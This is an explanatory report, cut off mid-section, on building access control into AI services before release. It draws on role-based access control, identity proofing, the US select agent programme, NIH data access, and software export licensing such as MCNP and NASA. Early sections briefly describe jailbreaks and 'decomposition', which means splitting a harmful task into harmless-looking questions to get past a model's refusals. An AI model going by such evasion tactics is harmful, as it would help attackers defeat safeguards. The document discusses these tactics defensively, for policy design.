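# Building access control into AI systems before release: user tiers, identity checks and accountable custodians

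## What is access control for AI capabilities, and why design it before release?

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what on a shared system. A bank uses it to let tellers enter deposits but allow only supervisors to correct them. AI developers now apply it to their models by deciding which customers may use a given ability, on what conditions, and who can revoke that access. Such decisions are needed for dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both legitimate work and serious harm. Finding software flaws is one example, because repairing the flaws and breaking in through them both require that skill.

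### The dual-use dilemma

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher may need the answer to choose a vaccine target, but someone else could use the same answer to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. Both could type identical words, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the question. This is a grey-zone request, meaning that its harmfulness depends on who makes it and why.

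An AI service that has only the text of a request can't tell whether it came from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Refusing such requests turns away researchers (over-refusal), while answering them may help attackers (under-refusal). Under-refusals add up because an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and collect the answers one at a time, a tactic known as decomposition.

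Some services try to infer the context from the rest of the conversation. But Wybitul points out that the user supplies all of that context, and an attacker can claim to work at a vaccine institute as easily as a real employee can. Developers put much effort into making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, but even perfect resistance would not establish who the user is.

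Developers face the same problem when they decide whether to release a model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) argues that unless developers can give different users different access, they must either release the dangerous abilities along with the useful ones or withhold both. Access control provides a checked fact about the user, which no prompt contains. Wybitul proposes refusing grey-zone requests by default and allowing them for verified users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), lists restricting access to vetted user groups and use cases among its defences against misuse, along with safety training and monitoring. How much the restriction achieves depends on the check behind it. A credential can show who someone is and perhaps where they work, but it is much weaker evidence of what they intend.

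### Rights, roles and least privilege

Most of the vocabulary dates from the years when many people first began to share one computer. The general form comes from Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, who described an access matrix. It has a row for each party that acts, a column for each thing that needs protection, and in each cell the rights that the one has over the other. Lampson called the acting parties "domains", though "subjects" is now the more common word, and called the protected things "objects". In his worked example one domain owns a file, may read and write it, and has given two other domains the right to read it. A matrix for an AI service might look like this:

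| | General biology | Viral surface proteins | Finding software flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine researcher | use | use, with logging | none |
| Security tester | use | none | use, with logging |
| Anonymous visitor | use | none | none |

The matrix works only if the system correctly identifies the user each row refers to. In Lampson's idealised system, the computer attaches the sender's name to every message, and the sender can't change it. If process 6389 sends three numbers, the receiver gets four, and the first is 6389. The claim "I am a virologist" in a prompt is like the three numbers, because the sender chose it, while an account name attached by the service is like the 6389. Lampson also gave each right an optional "copy flag", which lets the holder pass the right on to others. An AI provider can leave that flag off in its own records, but a customer can still lend a colleague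 a password.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles that security engineers still teach. Least privilege gives each user and program only the permissions the job requires, which limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer users and programs to investigate when something goes wrong. Fail-safe defaults deny access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this because wrongly refused users will complain and reveal the mistake, while wrongly admitted users may go unnoticed. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, and therefore a reliable way to identify the source of every request.

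A full matrix soon becomes unmanageable. With 1,000 users and 50 capabilities, it has 50,000 cells, and somebody has to revise a row whenever a person changes jobs. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) observed that organisations often decide access by job: a doctor may prescribe a drug, and a pharmacist may dispense it but not prescribe it. They therefore attached permissions to roles instead of individual users. An administrator adds people to roles and removes them, and a doctor cannot give a nurse the right to prescribe.

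Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, wrote the scheme as two relations. User assignment, UA, links users to roles, and permission assignment, PA, links permissions to roles. A user *u* can exercise a permission *p* only through some role *r* for which (*u*, *r*) is in UA and (*p*, *r*) is in PA. For two customers of an AI service, the whole policy could take four lines:

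```
UA:  Haddad              ->  vaccine researcher
UA:  Brandt              ->  security tester
PA:  vaccine researcher  ->  answers on viral surface proteins
PA:  security tester     ->  search for flaws in software
```

If Haddad leaves her institute, the administrator deletes only the first line. With ten roles and one role per user, the administrator needs only 1,000 user assignments and at most 500 permission assignments instead of 50,000 cells. The model also lets a user switch on only some of her roles in a session, so Haddad can draft a grant application without her virology permissions active.

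Sandhu and colleagues warned that a careless security officer can set up roles that violate least privilege, and they left the control of sequences of operations outside their model. The second gap matters for decomposition, because a role check that evaluates each request separately will pass a long series of permitted questions regardless of what the answers reveal together.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. It applies to the people who run a system as well as those who use it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example is a payment, which one employee initiates and another authorises. A strict version forbids anyone to hold both roles. A looser version lets people hold both but not authorise payments they initiated, so the computer must check the individual as well as the role. Sandhu and colleagues described mainframe systems in which an operator could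 use all resources but not change permissions, a security officer could change permissions but not use resources, and an auditor could read the logs. An AI company could apply the same rule by not letting the employee who approves an applicant be the only one who reviews what that applicant later does.

### Knowing who is asking

Before a service can apply a role, it has to connect the request to a person. Identity proofing establishes that an account belongs to a particular real person or organisation. In NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, an applicant submits evidence, and the provider checks that it is genuine and accurate, then opens an account and registers one or more authenticators to it, such as a password or a device that holds a cryptographic key. Authentication happens at login, when the service checks that the user is the person the account belongs to. NIST's *Glossary* defines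 it more narrowly, as proof that the claimant possesses and controls an authenticator for that account, which does not fully prove who is at the keyboard. Authorisation is the decision about what the authenticated user may do.

Each of these can fail while the others work. If a thief steals Haddad's password, authentication fails even though the proofing was sound. If she moves to a job in marketing and nobody removes her role, proofing and authentication both work, but her authorisation is out of date. A genuine researcher who is correctly logged in and authorised could still mean harm. A developer's assurance that it "verifies" its users is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies which of these it checks and how often.

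### Hosted models and structured access

These controls work only if the developer can inspect requests. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls, and every request passes through a gateway, which identifies the user and applies that user's permissions. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's parameters, the numbers produced by training, for anyone to download, run and alter. Requests to those copies never reach the developer, so it cannot refuse them.

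*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) builds a general proposal for AI on this contrast. Until then, researchers had mostly debated which information to publish, such as code and weights. Shevlane argued that a model is also a tool, and that a developer can let people use it without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. OpenAI was already doing an early form of this with its GPT-3 language models. It offered them only to approved users through an online interface, and it sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords), those it disallowed (spam) and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts).

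Structured access combines two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Developers can build them into the model or into the procedures around it. For example, a developer who does not want a model to give medical diagnoses can remove medical text from the training data, or can vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls keep users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Without them, a user who has the weights can retrain the model to learn an ability that the developer left out.

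Shevlane argues against selective publication on the grounds that know-how has no "sweet spot" at which a reader knows enough to use it for good but not for harm. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full system. Published information also spreads from one recipient to the next, and the publisher cannot take it back.

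The difference is clearest when a developer wants to withdraw access. On a hosted service, the developer can close one account or remove a capability for everyone, but it cannot recall published weights. Software that runs on the customer's own machine but needs a licence key falls between the two, because the key can expire. Shevlane thought such keys were probably less secure than hosting, and noted that the developer cannot monitor how the customer uses the software. Even on a hosted service, withdrawing access stops only future use, because users keep the answers they have already received. Saltzer and Schroeder called controlling information after its release "putting strings on information", and in 1975 they found that systems attempting it were rare and incomplete.

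Shevlane addressed the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling it. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. The second point is a fair argument against equating openness with democratic control, but it doesn't show that companies will choose well. The case for structured access therefore depends heavily on outside rules, which Shevlane could propose but had no existing examples of to cite.

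### What has to come before release

Designing access control before release means making the choices that later permissions depend on before the system has outside users. The permissions themselves can still change. Saltzer and Schroeder thought provisions for changing access were at least as important as the initial rules, and a hosted service can add a new access tier (a level of permitted capability with its own conditions) or a classifier (a separate model that labels requests or answers by topic or risk) long after launch. The case for early design is therefore very strong for open weights, where the developer cannot revise the controls after release, but fairly weak for the settings of a hosted service's gateway.

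Developers also do not know far in advance what a model will be able to do. Shah and colleagues address this uncertainty by defining capability thresholds, testing models against them, and preparing safeguards on a schedule based on forecasts of when a model will cross each one.

The choice of training data is the hardest to reverse. Shah and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that removing what a model has learned had so far proved technically elusive and might damage beneficial uses too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which sets out a way to match access to capability, proposes that its lowest tier, meant for learners, be "bounded by design rather than by a policy applied afterwards". But if there is only one model, leaving material out of its training data also deprives specialists of that knowledge. The most thorough solution would be to train a separate model for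 each capability profile, the set of capabilities that a model has when it serves a given user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* calls this a gold standard but prohibitively expensive for the largest models, since ten profiles would require training ten models.

As a cheaper option, the same paper proposes training one model so that its knowledge of fields such as virology and cybersecurity is stored in separable parts. The experiments used models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial models. The method may or may not work at full scale, but a developer who wants to use it has to adopt it before training starts.

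Logging is easy to add after release, but it won't cover requests the developer has already answered. An investigator who suspects that someone spread a harmful task over several weeks needs a stored history under one account. That history also links named people to sensitive questions, and Wybitul lists surveillance and leaks among the risks of his own scheme. Users have reason to want to know before they sign up what the service keeps, for how long, and who may read it.

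Contracts can do some of what software cannot, and Saltzer and Schroeder listed them among the external means of protection. They also noted that when an owner wants to revoke access to a file someone is using, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off at once may be severely disruptive. An AI developer would face the same problem if it wanted to revoke access for a security firm that relies on its model in daily work. Both sides can plan ahead if the original terms state when the developer may suspend access and whether staff may share accounts. Otherwise the developer has to renegotiate with customers who already depend on the service.

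*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* says that registration, identity checks and monitoring for its more capable systems are meant to make someone identifiable accountable for use, keep a record of that use, and leave a way to intervene. A custodian is a named person or body that grants, reviews and withdraws access and answers for how it is used. The custodian might work for the developer, or might be the head of a customer's laboratory who vouches for its members. An account in the logs shows who made a request, while the custodian has to explain why that account had access. A developer can appoint custodians after launch, but they will inherit accounts they did not approve and will have to review each one before they can reasonably answer for it.

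## How does biological research decide who may handle dangerous material and data?

American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already work under legally appointed custodians. The Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 2003, regulates who may possess, use and transfer "select agents". These are pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin, that the government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme jointly with an agency of the Department of Agriculture. At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered and 8,902 people had approved access.

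### Registering the laboratory and its Responsible Official

*Select Agents and Toxins*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires an institution to obtain a certificate of registration before it may hold a select agent. The institution's application lists the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the rooms and the planned work. Inspectors visit before the programme issues the certificate, which covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years.

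A laboratory that wants to change any of this must apply for an amendment and wait for approval. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, 551 of which changed the description of a laboratory's work. Research plans change, so tying permission to a purpose creates steady paperwork. A few kinds of experiment need separate approval even in a registered laboratory, including some that would make a select agent resistant to drugs. The programme received two such requests in 2024 and approved both.

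Each institution must appoint a Responsible Official, who has the authority to act for the institution and ensures that it follows the rules. This person must be physically present at the site and ensure that every registered space is inspected each year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* allows only one such official at a time, with an approved alternate who takes over in the official's absence. The program also advises that the official should control or influence budgets, since repairs and security systems cost money. An institution that loses its official must report this immediately and may keep working with select agents only if it appoints another government-approved person.

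### Checking each person

Under the rules, anyone who possesses an agent or is able to gain possession of one has access to it and needs individual approval. A cleaner who could open the freezer must therefore be approved, be escorted by someone who is, or be kept from the agents by an extra lock.

The Responsible Official first requests approval for a named person, who then sends a form and fingerprints directly to the FBI. According to the FBI (2024), its analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. The CDC or its partner agency uses the result, called a security risk assessment, to decide whether to approve the person. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the grounds for automatic refusal, which include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, unlawful immigration status and a dishonourable discharge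 from the armed forces. The programme may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

This process separates duties between the laboratory and the government. The Responsible Official can nominate people but cannot approve them, and a laboratory can turn away someone the government has approved if that person has no legitimate need for access. Approval lasts up to three years. The identification number stays with the person, so a second institution can add an approved researcher without a new FBI check.

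In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 people as ineligible. Seven were in the country unlawfully and six had a disqualifying conviction. Four people appealed, all unsuccessfully. The low number of refusals is hard to interpret because people who expect to fail may never apply. The automatic grounds for refusal concern a person's record and legal status, not their plans.

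Starting such a system caused delays. The FBI had 3,855 applications waiting in November 2003, but cut that to 401 by June 2004. Registering an institution can take far longer. One application from 2019 was not approved until 2024.

### Suitability checks for the most dangerous agents

The programme's Tier 1 group contains the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties, including the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. About half of registered institutions hold at least one. These institutions must assess each person's suitability themselves, in addition to the FBI check. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance*, the aim is to reduce insider threats, such as an attacker posing as a legitimate researcher or an honest employee coerced into helping.

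The Federal Select Agent Program recommends that institutions assess the "whole person" before granting access. An institution can check work history, degrees and professional licences, interview the applicant, and ask referees about the applicant's reliability and judgement. It can also consider minor offences that the FBI check would ignore, how long ago they happened and how honestly the applicant describes them. This assessment reveals more about the applicant than a database search, but it leaves more room for inconsistent or unfair decisions.

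Monitoring continues after approval. Staff must have a way to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues, and the Federal Select Agent Program suggests annual performance evaluations and periodic reviews of criminal records and visa status. Institutions can also limit what approved people may do. The program notes that not every user needs access at all times, and recommends that the Responsible Official make the final decision after others review the justification.

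Tier 1 laboratories must also have at least three physical barriers, and only approved people may pass the last one. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. For smallpox virus, the rules add a fourth barrier and require a Top Secret clearance for anyone who enters unescorted.

### Inventories, inspections and withdrawal of access

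A laboratory must keep a current inventory of the agents in long-term storage, recording where each came from, who moved it and what they used it for. It must count them again when a collection moves, when a lead scientist arrives or leaves, or after a theft or loss. A transfer to another laboratory needs advance authorisation, and the recipient must confirm delivery within two business days.

Institutions reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024. They recovered the material in one case, and the other eight were record-keeping problems, such as someone using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. Even accurate records could miss a theft. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) warned that counting vials can give a false sense of security, because pathogens replicate. A thief could take a trace from a vial, grow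 more elsewhere and leave the count unchanged.

The government may inspect without notice and copy any relevant records. It carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. The harshest penalties, suspending or revoking a registration, are rare, and the programme imposed neither in 2024. It can instead agree a corrective plan with the institution or refer the institution to investigators, who can seek fines.

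When an institution loses its registration, it must immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow instructions for their disposal. When one person loses access, the Responsible Official must ensure the access ends by collecting keys, changing locks or disabling passwords. If the institution made the decision, the official must also immediately report it and the reasons to the programme. An institution has 30 days to appeal and an individual has 180, but the refusal or revocation stays in force in the meantime.

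### Reviewing the research itself

Approval to handle a pathogen is separate from the decision about whether a particular experiment should go ahead. For federally funded work, a system for reviewing dual-use research governs that decision.

The US policy of May 2024 asked lead scientists to check their own proposals against two categories. Category 1 covered research on listed agents and toxins that might produce one of nine worrying results, such as resistance to treatment. Category 2 covered work that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic. A committee at the scientist's institution, called the institutional review entity, assessed the risks and benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The funding agency had to approve the plan, and Category 2 proposals also went through a department-level review. Each institution named a contact for dual-use research, who answered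 questions about the policy and dealt with the funding agency. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) lists waiting to see how agencies put the policy into practice as one of Congress's options.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but an executive order of 5 May called for its revision or replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means research that makes a biological agent more harmful. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy. Institutions that had prepared for the 2024 rules did not know what would replace them.

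The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, if serious harm to society could follow. Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive money after review. The process has several steps:

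1. The lead scientist assesses the proposal and attests to the result in writing.
2. If the proposal might qualify, the scientist and the institutional review entity, which has at least five expert members without conflicts of interest, analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding it, they also write a plan to prevent the dangerous outcome.
3. An official called the institutional contact for dangerous gain-of-function research certifies that the application is accurate.
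4. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides.

If approved work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that violates the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the consequences of the research. The new approach can cover any biological agent, including those a list would miss, but it is harder to apply and depends on judgement, first of all that of the scientist seeking funding. The policy partly addresses this by letting the national body audit each year up to 25% of the proposals that scientists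 have declared harmless. The funding ban does not cover private research, but institutions that take federal life-science money must look for such research on their premises and report it each year.

The ban exempts purely computational work, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The ban applies to proposals to build such designs in the laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

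The system is still in transition in late 2026. The policy's deadlines, counted from its date, gave agencies until mid-October to set up the national review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Universities and companies with federal life-science funding have until mid-January 2027 to establish their committees and name their contacts. The 2025 suspension of federally funded research that might be dangerous continues until the guidance and review body are in place.

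### Controlling genetic data and DNA orders

Information is harder to secure than a pathogen, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long shared it selectively. Its controlled-access databases hold genetic and health data from research participants. The main concern is privacy, because a genome can identify its donor even without a name.

A senior scientist applies by describing the project and listing the colleagues who will use the data. A signing official, who can legally bind the institution, must co-sign and accept the terms of use. A data access committee of NIH staff then checks whether the project fits what the data's donors agreed to. If the donors consented only to diabetes research, for example, the committee should refuse a study of intelligence. Approval lasts a year, after which the scientist must report on progress and renew, or close the project and destroy the data.

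Approved users may download the files, so NIH depends on their institutions to protect them. Since January 2025, institutions with new or renewed approvals have had to attest that their systems meet NIST Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for sensitive government information held on computers outside the federal government. An attestation is a much weaker check than a select agent inspection, because NIH usually takes the institution's word for its security. Users must report a breach promptly, and NIH can suspend or end their access. In April 2025, NIH also barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from these databases. Researchers have since proposed graded controls for pathogen data too, called Biosecurity Data Levels.

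Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of companies that make DNA to order, compare each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous organisms and verify who is buying. If a sequence matches, staff ask about the customer's institution and intended use before deciding whether to ship. As with grey-zone requests, the order alone may not reveal who means harm. An attacker can also split an order among several companies so that each sees only a harmless fragment. A 2024 US government framework required scientists with federal funding to buy from companies that screen. The May 2025 executive order also called for that framework to be revised or replaced.

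### How well the controls have worked, and what they cost

The programme's safety record is good. According to its 2024 report, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public since 2003. The record is weaker evidence that vetting prevents deliberate misuse, which is so rare that two decades without an attack would be likely even if vetting achieved little.

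The best-known case of suspected insider misuse came before the FBI checks existed. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher with a security clearance at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the case. The National Research Council's 2011 *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* found the genetic evidence consistent with an origin in a flask that Ivins controlled, but concluded that science alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. The council did not assess the other evidence the FBI relied on.

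If the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker would have passed any check of identity, employer or professional need. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts who studied Ivins's medical records reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known of it. That finding supports the later suitability rules for Tier 1 agents, but the rules work only if employees and colleagues disclose such information, and staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to withhold it.

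Scientists worried that the rules would drive people out of the field. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*. They compared publications on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the new laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. After 2002, more papers came out each year, more authors joined the field, and more organisations worked together. But authors also left at a higher rate, which did not happen in the control group, and US researchers collaborated less with foreign colleagues on anthrax work that did not involve live, virulent bacteria.

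The largest effect was on cost. Select agent research became roughly two to five times as expensive, measured by papers published per million dollars of US research funding. The rules probably explain only some of that increase, because funding surged after the 2001 attacks and some of the money went to buildings and product development, which yield few papers. Still, the study suggests that counting the researchers who remain in a field can miss much of the burden that controls put on them.

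### What carries over to a hosted AI service

Much of the select agent system consists of decisions about people and institutions, which an AI developer could copy. The parts that rely on a physical object need a substitute, and for some of them no substitute exists.

| Laboratory control | On a hosted AI service |
|---|---|
| Registration for specific agents and activities | Carries over as registration for specific capabilities and projects |
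| Responsible Official on site | Carries over, but the official cannot watch people who work remotely |
| FBI records check | Needs government help, because companies cannot search these databases |
| Locked rooms, barriers and escorts | No direct equivalent; login checks have to keep intruders out |
| Inventory of vials | Replaced by a log of requests, which does not track copies of the answers |
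| Collecting keys and securing agents | The developer can close the account at once but cannot recover past answers |

A hosted service has an advantage over a laboratory in record-keeping because its gateway can log every request automatically, while a laboratory depends on busy people to update an inventory.

A developer can't control answers that users have saved, just as NIH can't control files that researchers have downloaded. It has to rely on contracts, security at the user's institution and the threat of losing future access. Distance also doesn't protect an AI service as it does a laboratory. A thief who wants anthrax must get into a particular building, but someone with a stolen password can use an AI service from another continent.

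Scale may be the hardest difference to overcome. The select agent programme conducts individual FBI checks and regular inspections for fewer than 9,000 people, and some institutions still wait years to register. An AI developer could vet a small group this carefully for access to its most dangerous capabilities, but not every biology student who asks about viruses. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory with less than a set amount of certain toxins doesn't need to register, but a supplier must still record the recipient's identity and reason for needing the toxin, and report anything suspicious. A developer could treat moderately sensitive capabilities the same way, though it would need to track total use across accounts, since a user could otherwise exceed the limit by opening several.

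## How do suppliers of sensitive software control who uses it?

A supplier of toxins can track how much it has shipped, but a software supplier cannot count the copies its customers make. Even so, governments and companies have tried for decades to limit who may run certain programs. Their methods range from checking every applicant's citizenship to having internet companies shut down servers that run stolen copies.

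### Individual licences for a nuclear code

MCNP is a program from Los Alamos National Laboratory that simulates how neutrons and other radiation pass through matter. Engineers use it to design radiation shielding and to check that stored nuclear fuel can't start a chain reaction. The same calculations could help a weapons programme, so the US government controls exports of the code.

Users outside Los Alamos get MCNP from the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center* (Valentine, 2024) reported that RSICC had distributed more than 26,000 copies of MCNP since 2010. Valentine (2023) estimated that about half of the copies went to US universities and organisations backed by RSICC's sponsors, and over 27% to foreign organisations.

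The applicant is always a person, even when a university or company wants the software. RSICC uses the applicant's citizenship to decide which export rules and approval process apply. It also screens the applicant's organisation against government lists of denied parties and reviews the intended use. The University of Florida tells its researchers that they must pass an export-control review and a nonproliferation review before receiving a licence. Citizens of countries not on an approved list need a specific government authorisation.

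The applicant's purpose matters even if they live in the United States and work for an American employer. Anyone who wants to provide a foreign person with technology for certain sensitive nuclear activities, such as enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, needs specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy.

RSICC also varies which form of the software it delivers. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* offers US citizens a choice between an executable, which runs but is hard to read or change, and a package that includes the source code. It advises everyone else to request the executable, because asking for source code may delay approval.

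RSICC's *Single-User Software License for MCNP® Software Code* allows only the named licensee to use the program, only for the purpose stated in the request, and only while employed at the named organisation. A doctoral student who graduates and joins a company loses the right to use MCNP, even if the work stays the same. The licensee may make backups but no other copies. A separate export agreement restricts sending the software elsewhere and forbids military use without government approval.

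These terms are strict, but RSICC can do little to enforce them on a licensee's own computer. It can't see what the former student calculates or whether she has deleted the program, but it does have a record of who received each copy and why. Valentine noted that the Department of Energy's inspector general, the FBI and federal prosecutors had all used such records in investigations of RSICC customers. Los Alamos adds a small check by requiring a licence from anyone who wants to attend an MCNP class.

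RSICC can also let people use a program without giving them a copy. It runs a secure cloud server for international projects such as ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, and Valentine presented the server as a way to address concerns about access. Purdue University's *RSICC License Request* describes a similar arrangement on a smaller scale. The university installs RSICC programs on a central service instead of on separate university machines, but it still lets licensees install the software on their own devices at their own risk.

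Little public evidence shows how often MCNP has reached people who should not have it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iranian Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* lists a February 2002 paper in which Iranian researchers compared their results with those of MCNP-4B, an earlier version. The United States had a trade embargo on Iran at the time, but the paper's title doesn't show whether the researchers had a copy of the code or how they might have obtained one.

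### NASA's release categories

RSICC decides about each applicant, while NASA first decides what kind of applicant may have each program. Its catalogue for 2025–2026 offers more than 1,200 programs, according to NASA (2025). In the previous edition, NASA (2023) assigned every program to one of these release types:

- **Open source:** anyone may use, change and share the program.
- **General public:** anyone may have it, with no export restrictions.
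- **US and foreign:** US persons may have it, and others may under special circumstances. A US person is broadly a citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation.
- **US only:** US persons may have it, but need NASA's written approval to pass it on.
- **US government purpose:** people may use it only on the government's behalf. Some of these programs are limited to a particular contract, to government agencies, or to NASA's own staff and contractors.

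Programs from one field can fall into different categories. NASA offers the general public FLOPS, which helps engineers sketch new aircraft designs. Only US persons can get FUN3D, which simulates airflow around an aircraft in much more detail.

At NASA, the developer of a program proposes a category before release. The request form covers whether recipients will get source code, an executable or both, whether the military paid for the work, and whether any export restrictions apply. The developer cannot approve the release alone. For a public release, the office responsible for the software makes a recommendation, and NASA's patent lawyers and export-control staff, among others, must agree to it.

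Would-be users then apply. NASA expects about 7,000 requests a year, and each must include at least the applicant's intended use, citizenship, country of residence, address and phone number (Federal Register, 2026). NASA's rules on releasing software require a usage agreement and a record of the recipient's contact details, the version supplied and the date of transfer (NASA, 2023).

Of the four cases, NASA's system is the closest to deciding access before launch, because NASA chooses who is eligible for a program before anyone outside can request it. However, each category covers a whole program, so NASA can't give a foreign student just the harmless parts of FUN3D unless it prepares a separate version.

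The request system also protects only the software that people obtain through it. Its form asks for citizenship, but someone can avoid the form by getting the program by email from a person who already has it. NASA's Office of Inspector General described how an engineer at a Chinese state-owned aerospace company allegedly posed as friends and colleagues of American researchers and asked them for aerospace software or its source code. Some of them sent it, unknowingly breaking export law. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NASA employees and their collaborators had believed for years that they were sharing software with colleagues. Prosecutors charged the engineer in September 2024 with 14 counts of wire fraud and 14 of aggravated identity theft.

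### Export rules and the empowered official

Under US export rules, letting a foreign national in the United States see controlled technology or source code counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. A university may therefore need a government licence before a visiting researcher can read a colleague's controlled code. The rule relies on nationality, which is fairly easy to check but only a rough guide to risk.

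Many institutions control access with a technology control plan, a set of written rules for one project or item. A typical plan identifies the controlled material, lists who may see it, specifies how to secure the rooms and computers, and names someone to oversee these measures. For example, a laboratory might keep source code in a folder that only five listed people can open, and update the list whenever someone joins or leaves. Such a plan applies least privilege inside an institution that already has the software legally. It still relies on the listed people, any of whom could email the code to an impostor.

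The US arms regulations, which cover military technology, require an "empowered official" to sign a company's application for an export licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (*22 CFR 120.67*, 2022) gives this official independent authority to inquire into any aspect of a proposed export, verify that it is legal, and refuse to sign without suffering any adverse consequences. That protection is important because a refusal may lose the employer a sale. The Responsible Official at a pathogen laboratory has a similar role, but the arms rule is unusually explicit about protecting the person who refuses.

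The best-documented failure among these cases shows what can happen without an independent check, although the arms rules did not apply to the software involved. Universities Space Research Association (USRA), a nonprofit, sold licences for aeronautics software under a contract with NASA. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Castro Valley Resident Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting American Aviation Technology* (2023), an administrator, Jonathan Soong, screened the customers, handled the sales, generated the licences and exported the software.

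One prospective customer, Beihang University in Beijing, had been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2001, so exports to it needed a government licence. Soong knew this. In May 2017 a university representative suggested buying the software in the name of a small company. Soong agreed to use an intermediary, and in July 2018 he arranged for the university to receive the passcodes while the other company paid. The passcodes could have served as a second barrier, but the same employee controlled them.

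The scheme ended only after NASA asked about sales to Chinese buyers. Soong fabricated evidence that he had checked the buyers, then confessed when USRA's lawyers confronted him. He pleaded guilty in January 2023 and received a 20-month prison sentence. The Justice Department (2025) declined to prosecute USRA, which had reported the crime within days of his confession. USRA disciplined a supervisor and repaid the $161,000 in licence sales that Soong had embezzled, along with $94,000 of his salary.

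The damage to national security was probably small. Soong made only four unlicensed exports, and the software drew on a publicly available textbook. It belonged to the least restricted class of controlled goods, which often need no licence unless the buyer or the purpose is a concern. The weakness in the process was more serious because it lasted from 2017 to 2020. If USRA had required a second employee to approve each buyer before Soong could issue passcodes, he would have had to deceive or recruit that person. The intermediary might still have fooled an honest reviewer who checked only the name on the order.

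### Cobalt Strike and its stolen copies

Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for simulating cyberattacks. Companies hire security specialists, known as red teams, to break into their networks and report weaknesses, and the tool lets them imitate a real intruder. Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and the security firm Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

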